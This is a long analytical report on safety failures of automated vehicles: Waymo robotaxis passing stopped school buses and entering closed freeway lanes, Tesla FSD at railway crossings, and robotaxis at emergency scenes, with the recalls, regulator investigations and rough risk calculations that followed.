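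The Atlanta district's cases begin in May, three months before the August 2025 release that Waymo blames, so the fault in the recall can't account for all of them. Waymo's chronology says its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing, which also suggests that robotaxis were already passing some school buses before the release. Those earlier cases evidently had some other cause, which the recall filing does not explain.

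### After the fix

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children were travelling. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had done so. Waymo had not stopped, and *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company would not, because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

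BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Austin had listed at least five violations since Waymo first told it of a fix. Some of those robotaxis may still have had the old software, because the update took twelve days to reach the whole fleet. By late January, that delay no longer explained the violations. Austin's count had risen to 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the district said that violations had continued after the December recall. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

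#### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

One of the later incidents unfolded differently and may have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the incident, which happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turn lane but no divider, so traffic both ways has to stop for a school bus.

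A bus heading west had stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi heading east was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind the robotaxi followed.

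The software was right to stop at first, but the human check, added for safety, led to a violation. The question was about as simple as a remote agent could get. The preliminary report does not explain why the agent got it wrong, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

The design of the exchange matters as much as the agent's mistake. Waymo says its software can reject an agent's advice, but in this case one wrong word was enough to let the vehicle go. A robotaxi that waits for a bus whose signals are off loses a minute or so, while one that passes a bus whose signals are on may hit a child. It would therefore make sense to let the vehicle go only when the agent's answer and the vehicle's own camera detections both indicate that the signals are off.

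Even very reliable agents would make such errors regularly in a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that the robotaxis met 10,000 stopped school buses a week and sent agents a question about one in ten of them. If agents answered wrongly once in a thousand times, the fleet would still pass one bus a week because of a wrong answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a robotaxi may pass a stopped bus. This was the first question in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent five weeks before the Oltorf Street incident.

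The recall's fix could not have prevented this because it changed what the software does after determining that the signals are on. On Oltorf Street, the software was still trying to determine whether they were. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the agency had added another from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a safety engineer, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Koopman also concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem.

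### Are human drivers any better?

Five human drivers passed the same bus on Oltorf Street, four of them before the robotaxi did. People illegally pass school buses often enough that Austin fits its buses with cameras to catch them. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of human violations before deciding on the recall. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

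That may be true, but Waymo's filing gives no rates for people or robotaxis. The comparison requires the share of human drivers who pass illegally when they meet a stopped school bus, and the same share for robotaxis. A camera on a bus records the cars that pass but can't easily establish how many stopped further back. Even the unusually detailed account of Oltorf Street includes the number of vehicles that passed the bus (six) but not the number that stayed.

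A rate per mile is easier to calculate but less useful. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover that distance. But many of the fleet's miles were at night, at weekends or in places where no camera would have caught a violation, and Waymo counted only citations that it linked to this one fault. NPR notes that independent analyses support the company's wider safety record, but that record covers crashes and injuries, not how often robotaxis obey a stop arm.

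In a December 2025 request, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer does not appear to be public.

One reason to hold robotaxis to a higher standard than the average human driver is that they share software. A person who drives past a stop arm is usually impatient or inattentive, but a fault in a software release affects every vehicle in the fleet, and all of them can repeat the mistake each school morning until somebody notices. Sharing software also makes the fault much easier to correct, provided the company has identified the right one.

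### The recall query of November 2026

In early November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

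Neither report gives the number of incidents that "most" refers to. If NHTSA counted every 2025 case from Austin and Atlanta, roughly 25 or more incidents must have happened afterwards. If it started from the 12 citations in the filing, "most" would require only a little over a dozen.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". Both this and NHTSA's account could be true, since the November 2025 fix could have been inadequate and later changes could have worked. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that time, and a robotaxi is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, came from its internal monitoring and never led to a citation. The number of violations per stopped bus encountered, taken from the vehicles' logs, would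 be much stronger evidence.

### Teslas at railway crossings

American railway crossings usually have a pair of red lamps that flash alternately, often with a gate arm that comes down across the lane. This ought to be one of the easier warnings for an automated vehicle to read, because one lamp is lit nearly all the time while they are flashing, the lamps are mounted at a known place beside the road, and trains sound their horns as they approach.

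In September 2025, NBC News investigated complaints about FSD at crossings. According to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025), six drivers described problems, four of them had video, and NBC found seven more videos online, dating back to June 2023. In one posted in July 2025, a person trying out Tesla's robotaxi service said the Tesla employee in the front seat had to intervene. Baio (2025), in *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, reported dozens of owners with similar stories, counting posts on online forums.

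Later that month, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to demand a formal investigation. In the letter, published by Markey's office (2025), they describe an Ohio crash as especially alarming. Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* and Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) cover other cases.

| Date and place | What the Tesla did | Outcome | Source |
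|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, reported May 2024 | Drove into a lowered gate after the signals had flashed for several seconds | Skidded off the road near the train | Senator Markey's office |
| Santa Monica, California, January 2025 | Drove onto the tracks | Driver ran a red light to get clear of a train | Jalopnik |
| Pennsylvania, 2025 | Drove onto the tracks | A train clipped the car | Jalopnik |
| California, reported March 2026 | Drove through the gate arms at 23 mph without slowing | Driver got off the tracks before the train arrived | Jalopnik |
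| August 2026 | Approached at 9 mph, slowed, then started to cross as the train came | Driver braked | Lambert |

The last of these involved Lei Xing, a motoring journalist whose car was running FSD version 14.3.7, the newest at the time. Lambert counted it as the third case the news site Electrek had documented that year.

These accounts come from drivers, who have an obvious motive to blame the software, and most include video but no vehicle logs. They also don't show how often the cars fail, because drivers rarely film the crossings where the car stops correctly. Still, the videos make the problem hard to dismiss. Newser's *Drivers Report Problems With Teslas, Railroad Crossings* adds that a Tesla failed again when its owner drove to a crossing with reporters, so at least one of the failures could be reproduced.

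#### Why hesitation is hard to supervise

A driver supervising FSD has to catch these mistakes, which is in some ways easier when the car doesn't brake at all. At 23 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 23 metres to stop. At that distance from a closed gate, an attentive driver can notice that the car isn't slowing.

The August 2026 case is harder. A car that slows down for flashing lights appears to be responding to them, so the driver has good reason not to intervene. Suppose the car has stopped 5 metres short of the rails and then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops it after about 3 metres. A driver who takes 2 seconds, which isn't slow for someone who thought the car was waiting, stops it after 5 metres, at the rails.

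### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025, eight days after the senators' letter. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern red traffic lights and wrong-way driving, but the agency also included railway crossings as a place where the same behaviour might arise.

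NHTSA's findings on traffic lights are also relevant to crossings. In six crashes, a Tesla on FSD entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of the cars had come to a complete stop first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA is also concerned with whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the supervising driver has no real chance to prevent it.

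By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included violations of signals, signs and markings at railway crossings in the definition of the alleged defect. For each crash, the agency asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to show which signals the software had detected, whether it had classified them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and the car's planned actions. The agency also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

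Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026 and do not appear to be public. The investigation still seems to be open. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it in October 2026 but reported no outcome. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a separate poor-visibility investigation, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026.

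### What might cause the crossing failures

Nobody outside Tesla knows why FSD fails at crossings, and Tesla may not fully know either. Experts cited by Newser call the software a "black box" whose developers may be unable to tell why it goes wrong in a particular situation. A few explanations are plausible, and they need not all apply to the same incident.

The experts mainly suspect that the training data contained too few crossings where the lights were flashing. In most recordings of human drivers at railway crossings, the lights are off and it is correct to drive across. If the lights were flashing in one recording out of a hundred, a network trained on those recordings would have 99 examples of crossing the tracks for each example of waiting. It could then miss the signal or give it too little weight. The California car that went through the gate at 23 mph fits this explanation well.

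In one of the videos, the Tesla seems to respond to a green traffic light on the far side of the crossing, according to Carscoops. If so, the software correctly detected a light but responded to the wrong one. Training on more pictures of crossing lamps might not fix this error, because the system would also have to learn that the nearer red signal overrides the green one behind it.

The hesitant approach in August 2026 suggests that the system may instead have treated the crossing lamps like the flashing red light above an ordinary junction, though no source has confirmed this. Such a system would slow or stop, find no cars coming along the road, and go. Drivers' accounts can't show which explanation is right, but the output of Tesla's detector, which NHTSA requested, might.

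The choice of sensors could also play a part. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, so it may not have been able to use the horns that Xing described as "pretty loud". Waymo's robotaxis have microphones and treat crossings more cautiously, and according to Newser they appear to have avoided these failures. But a lack of microphones does little to explain why FSD would miss a lowered gate and a pair of red lamps in clear view.

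### Stopping and staying stopped

In the Waymo incidents and some of the Tesla ones, the car slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signal still applied. Both companies' software seems to have treated the order to stop as one factor among several and reweighed them every fraction of a second. A planner that reconsiders a stop ten times a second makes 600 decisions a minute, and a single wrong one can set the car moving. It would be safer for the planner to hold the stop until the lights have gone out and the arm or gate has moved back. This rule needs an exception for stuck signals, which remote assistance or the person in the driver's seat could reasonably handle.

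Railway crossings should be easier to handle than school buses because they stay in one place. A map can list every crossing, so a robotaxi can slow down and look for the lamps even before its cameras detect them. School buses stop almost anywhere, so the robotaxi has to rely on detecting their signals, unless the bus also transmits its stop by radio.

The Dawn Project, a campaign group run by Dan O'Dowd, has staged many demonstrations in which a Tesla on FSD drove past a school bus with its stop sign out. Jalopnik describes one in which the car hit a child-sized dummy. O'Dowd is a long-standing opponent of Tesla and chose the conditions, so the demonstrations show that the failure can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

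Outsiders can also check more about Waymo than about Tesla. Waymo owns its whole fleet, found the priority fault in its own data within weeks, and had to describe the fault when it filed a recall. The description was specific enough for others to notice that this fault could not explain the Atlanta case in May or the wrong answer in January. Tesla does not appear to have filed any recall for railway crossings. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intends to recall cars for any change it makes to fix the alleged defect and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

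## Closed freeway lanes: Waymo's recalls and California's ban in 2026

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineering director, said that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of how they had behaved around construction sites and a police traffic break.

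Waymo reported 24 incidents involving closed freeway lanes or ramps during the year, 13 in the spring before a software fix and 11 in the autumn after it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into work zones |
| 18 May | Seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes |
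| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, 26E035, of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed the software fix |
| 25 June | Waymo began to return its cars to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California issued its order, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a second recall, 26E086, of 4,488 vehicles |

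### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

The six Phoenix robotaxis failed to recognise ramp closure signs. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they drove past the signs into pre-planned work zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place that included better awareness of closures, which the filing does not describe further. Since road agencies schedule such work in advance, a list of ramps to avoid would have been an obvious measure.

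The Bay Area robotaxis were already on the freeway, in the lane next to the closed one, and entered the closed lane by driving between the cones. The federal manual on traffic control devices recommends spacing cones along a closed lane no more than twice the speed limit apart, with the distance in feet and the speed in miles per hour. At 65 mph that allows gaps of 130 feet (about 40 metres), or several car lengths. Human drivers see the row of cones as a line, but an object detector reports small, separate objects, and unless other software joins them up, the planner is left with wide openings between them.

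In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Elliot Slade describes a ride with his fiancée in May from San Mateo towards San Francisco, which may have been one of the seven entries. He said the robotaxi struggled to merge where the lanes narrowed, then accelerated down the construction lane, past signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. Slade estimated that it drove at 70 mph for roughly 20 seconds, in which time it would have travelled about 630 metres. He said that nobody from Waymo answered until the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

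The entries also came in clusters, as you would expect from cars that share software. Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area cases happened on another. Several of those seven probably involved the same closure. If so, Waymo did not manage to warn the later cars after the first one entered the closed lanes.

### Two causes that can add up

Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to a failure to recognise the work zone, to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. The filing does not give the cause for each of the seven cars.

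The second cause resembles the priority fault behind the school bus recall. On the freeway, the competing priority was another hazard, such as a merging truck or a car braking ahead.

A simplified planner shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose it moves into a lane whenever

q × C < H

where q is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, C is the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H is the penalty for staying beside the hazard. Let H be 3 and C be 10. The car then keeps out of the lane as long as q is above 0.3. If the software misses most of the cones and puts q at 0.2, the car goes in, even though the penalties are sensible. If the software is 90% sure the lane is closed but C is only 3, the product is 2.7 and the car goes in again. These invented numbers show why fixing only one of the causes might not be enough.

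A closed lane can also look like the safest place on the road to a vehicle that doesn't recognise the closure. The lane has no merging trucks or braking cars, at least until the vehicle reaches the workers, so a planner that is good at avoiding other traffic will tend to choose it.

A robotaxi may sometimes have to swerve between two cones to avoid a collision, so always forbidding it to cross a line of cones would be unsafe. But a swerve takes a few seconds, and afterwards the car should slow down and look for a way out. Waymo says the defect is that its cars "may enter and drive at speed" in work zones, and Slade's 20 seconds are much too long for a swerve. The ranking of hazards could therefore explain how a car got into the closed lane, but probably not why it kept going. It most likely kept going because the software had not detected that the car was in a closed lane.

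Work zones are hard to recognise because they are arrangements of objects that vary widely and can disappear overnight. One may have barrels, a lit arrow board and a dozen workers, while another has a few cones and a parked truck. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assembled ROADWork, a public collection of work zone images and video, partly because earlier driving datasets included so few work zones. They found that general-purpose vision models did badly on these scenes but improved considerably after further training on them. This finding is relevant to the first of Waymo's causes but less so to the second, since a planner can receive accurate information about a work zone and still give something else priority. The results for general-purpose models also may not apply to Waymo's detectors, because Waymo has far more freeway footage than any public dataset.

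### What the June update changed

According to NHTSA's amended version of the filing, dated 2 July, Waymo's new software was better at recognising freeway work zones and gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards. When the car detected that it might be in a work zone, the software slowed it down and improved its response to authorised emergency vehicles. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned work zones and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one anyway.

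The speed reduction is probably the most useful of these for the workers, because it helps even when the others have failed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop from 70 mph, before counting any reaction time. From 25 mph it needs 9. (Waymo has not said how far its cars slow down.)

However, the speed reduction and the emergency vehicle response both depend on the car detecting that it may be in a work zone, and failing to recognise work zones was half of the original problem. The words "may be" suggest that Waymo set a fairly low threshold. That would be sensible, though the car would sometimes brake needlessly, for instance because of a stray cone on the shoulder.

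Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. However, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) puts it on 29 July in Phoenix, the first city. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, which would reconcile the accounts.

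### Eleven incidents after the fix

The fix was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for the second recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that in the first eight, the robotaxis did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or works vehicles. It also reports that on 6 November, Waymo adjusted where its cars could operate to make them less likely to enter closed lanes. Three days later, three robotaxis drove into a work zone marked with cones, and Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

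The adjustment of 6 November evidently relied on keeping cars away from closures instead of on recognising them better. This works only if the company knows which lanes are closed and when. Either the site of 9 November was missing from Waymo's information or the adjustment was too narrow to cover it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses robotaxis in the state, has said that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, dated this to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The recall also lists three cars entering a work zone, but on 9 November. The two accounts may describe the same event with different dates.

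They were more likely two events. The Burlingame entries of 5 November fall within the first period and could be three of the eight, and they would explain why Waymo changed its operating area the next day. The entries of 9 November would then explain the second round of restrictions. The car that met the traffic break on Interstate 280 is probably another of the eight, since the period ends on the day of that encounter and the cars failed to recognise patrol vehicles, among other things. If so, nobody has publicly described the other four incidents, from October or early November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that the three Burlingame cars went in on separate occasions, which could have been at different times on the same day.

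Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so incidents were almost as frequent after the June update as before it. But the rate per freeway mile may well have fallen, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it had added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September. The spring count is also incomplete, because Waymo's June filing mentions "other events" that it does not list. Waymo does not appear to have published its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars passed correctly, and without one of these figures nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped.

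### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was holding back northbound traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a traffic break, one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes, opening an empty stretch of road ahead where a crew can work. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

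Two friends in the front row of the held traffic filmed the Waymo robotaxi trying to pass the patrol cars. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it approaching the stopped line near John Daly Boulevard, edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer then swerved into the opening. Rivers adds that the robotaxi was briefly on the shoulder. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their cars to block the robotaxi and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. It was unclear whether anyone was inside.

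Other accounts make it sound more reckless. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes two patrol cars weaving across the freeway and the Waymo trying to speed past in the left lane, with a construction vehicle and workers ahead. Richman points out in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that at least one widely shared copy of the video is labeled as sped up, so the speed is hard to judge. In all the accounts, the car tried to get past and officers had to stop it physically.

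Unlike a closure marked with cones, a traffic break has no signs, fixed edge or fixed location. It consists only of moving police cars. Hogan once saw a single trooper hold back six lanes with one car, so at any moment most of those lanes had nothing blocking them. Even if a detector located every patrol car on Interstate 280 perfectly, the planner would still have an open path around them. That path is closed only because drivers understand that the officer does not want to be passed.

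The robotaxi had several clues: the patrol cars were moving slowly in the travel lanes with their lights on, the freeway beyond them was empty, and every other driver was waiting. Taken alone, most of these could have an ordinary explanation. A slow vehicle with flashing lights, for example, could be a tow truck that is fine to overtake. Software that has a Move Over rule for patrol cars on the shoulder but no rule for traffic breaks might well look for a gap on the far side, though whether that happened here is a guess. The robotaxi may have hesitated because its software detected a possible problem, or only because the gap kept changing size.

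It is also unclear whether the June update applied. The update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. A traffic break has no cones or work signs at the point where it meets traffic, so the software may not have switched to that behaviour. If so, Waymo had designed the fix for work zones, where it had last seen the problem, and the problem recurred in a traffic break.

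A cruder rule would probably have been enough on Interstate 280: a robotaxi should not pass a police car that is moving in the travel lanes with its lights on. Staying behind the police car would delay the robotaxi by a few minutes at worst, but passing it can put the robotaxi among people who believe the road is empty. The rule would need an exception for officers who wave traffic past, and Waymo has also had trouble with hand signals.

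The officers also had no way to tell the robotaxi what to do. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident. A human driver who tried the same thing would have heard a siren or a loudspeaker and could have expected a ticket. The officers' remaining option with the robotaxi was to block it with their own cars on the freeway, though they couldn't predict what it would do next.

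### California's order and the nationwide pause

The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing on California freeways without a human driver. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones with workers and equipment present. It also cited the traffic break.

The department was responding more to the repetition of incidents than to harm. According to CBS News, it pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. A regulator can reasonably accept a company's first explanation and fix, but it has less reason to rely on the company's own view of whether the next fix works when the same behaviour returns within months.

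California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) had announced new rules on 28 April, and Freedom Bunker notes that they allow the department to place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. The order could therefore bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its service on ordinary streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

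Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A company spokesperson said the suspension took effect on the same day as the ban (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The public learned of both six days later. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

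Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, along with a separate recall over police hand signals at junctions. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. As an interim measure, Waymo had stopped all of these vehicles from driving on freeways by 11 November. It told Reuters it was still working on the remedy (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times), and Rivers reported no final fix as of 30 November.

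### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and has said the same of all the closed-lane incidents in the second recall. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

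Independent figures agree, with some qualifications. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also had many more cars on the road there. The crash rate could still have fallen if mileage grew faster than accidents did.

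This record deserves weight because, if the claimed reductions are roughly right, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, a step California did not take. But the record is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo had offered freeway rides for less than a year, with a pause in the middle, so ordinary streets probably account for most of its driverless miles. As with stop arms, the crash figures also leave out violations that end without a crash.

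Eleven incidents without a collision are weak reassurance too. Suppose that each one had carried a 24% chance of a collision. The probability of getting through all eleven without one would be

(1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. The true risk per incident is probably much lower than 24%, since the cars' systems for avoiding obstacles and people were presumably still working. But a run of eleven can't rule out a risk that high, and the incidents were not independent, which makes the run less informative still.

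Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes drunk or at high speed. There appear to be no public figures on how often human drivers or the robotaxis do this per closure encountered.

Before it reviews the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual situations. It has given no timetable and has not said publicly how much evidence would be enough. As a rough guide, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in a thousand. It can collect some of these with staff behind the wheel and add many more by replaying recorded closures in simulation. Traffic breaks would need to be counted separately, because a car that handles coned-off lanes correctly could still try to overtake a patrol car leading a traffic break.

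## Emergency scenes: flares, cones and police hand signals

Robotaxis do most of their driving on ordinary streets, where they come across fires, crime scenes and police directing traffic by hand. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

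NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448. He refused to class emergency scenes as "edge cases", the engineers' term for the rare, extreme situations a system will meet.

He is probably right about large fleets. Suppose a vehicle comes across an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would come across about one a year, but a fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would come across 200 a week.

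The letter is less useful as evidence because it gives no dates, places or number of incidents. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), a law firm's review of that summer's policy changes, adds that the letter names no company, sets no performance standard and is not binding.

NHTSA had promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July, and several took place from 30 July. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a conference speech that day, Morrison said that a number of developers had already presented plans and that the response had included a recall. He called the talks "fruitful" and invited comments on new draft guidance, which will cover interactions with responders. The plans do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell what the meetings changed.

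### Smoke at a fire scene without cones

Morrison was probably referring to the recall that Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, filed on the date of his letter. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke. According to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, the fire was in a traffic lane and responders had not yet put out cones. Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed. Responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

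The smoke was therefore the main warning, and it probably hid any others. Most human drivers would slow down for thick smoke across a road, even without knowing what was behind it. Smoke is hard for an object detector to identify because it has no fixed shape or solid surface. Developers also have a reason to filter out faint lidar points that come and go, such as those from exhaust or steam. Such a filter could remove smoke from a fire too, though there is no public evidence that this happened here.

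Only the general cause is known. NHTSA (2026) states in its summary of the recall, which covers 105 vehicles, that the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". Zoox's vehicles could already detect some emergency scenes, and the company told regulators that its update adds the ability to respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations", as Quartz (2026) reported. Zoox also said it had found no other such event in its history, though with so few vehicles on the road, it may not have encountered many fires.

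A vehicle doesn't have to recognise smoke as a sign of fire to drive safely near it. It can keep to a speed at which it could stop within the distance its sensors can cover:

vt + v² / 2a ≤ D

Here v is the speed, t the system's reaction time, a the braking deceleration and D the clear distance ahead. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle with 20 metres of clear view can drive at about 30 mph, and one with 5 metres at about 12 mph. Keeping to these speeds would prevent most collisions with things in the smoke, but would not keep the vehicle out of the firefighters' way.

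Flares are hard to detect for a different reason. Caltrans lets responders put out flares first, so in the first minutes they may be the only markers on the road. A flare lying flat is two or three centimetres thick, and lidar will usually miss it at 50 metres, where neighbouring beams can be 17 centimetres apart. The system then has to rely on the camera to distinguish a small, glaring light on the ground from the reflection of a lamp on wet asphalt. It also has to treat several such lights as a line that closes a lane. NHTSA included flares in its list of missed signals but did not describe the cases.

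Other reports have even less detail. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, a lawyer who tracks robotaxi incidents describes a Waymo in Atlanta that carried a passenger past emergency vehicles and into an active crime scene. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* includes reports from Austin police of robotaxis that drove around barricades into closed construction zones and failed to follow officers' hand signals. Neither account explains the cause.

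### Recall 26E087: an officer out of sight

Waymo has acknowledged one problem with hand signals. It filed recall 26E087 on 19 November 2026, the same day as its second freeway recall and for the same 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the fullest account of the crash behind it:

1. On 8 May 2026, a robotaxi reached a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped.
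2. Cross traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
3. The junction appeared clear, and the robotaxi moved off.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same event, although the public copy, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), omits the day. At 10:01 a.m. in Austin, a driverless robotaxi was heading west towards a junction where police were directing traffic. It stopped, then entered the junction after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed a southbound car to go, and the corners of the two vehicles' front bumpers collided. The robotaxi had slowed to yield and was travelling at 8 mph. Waymo reported no injuries, but tow trucks took both vehicles away.

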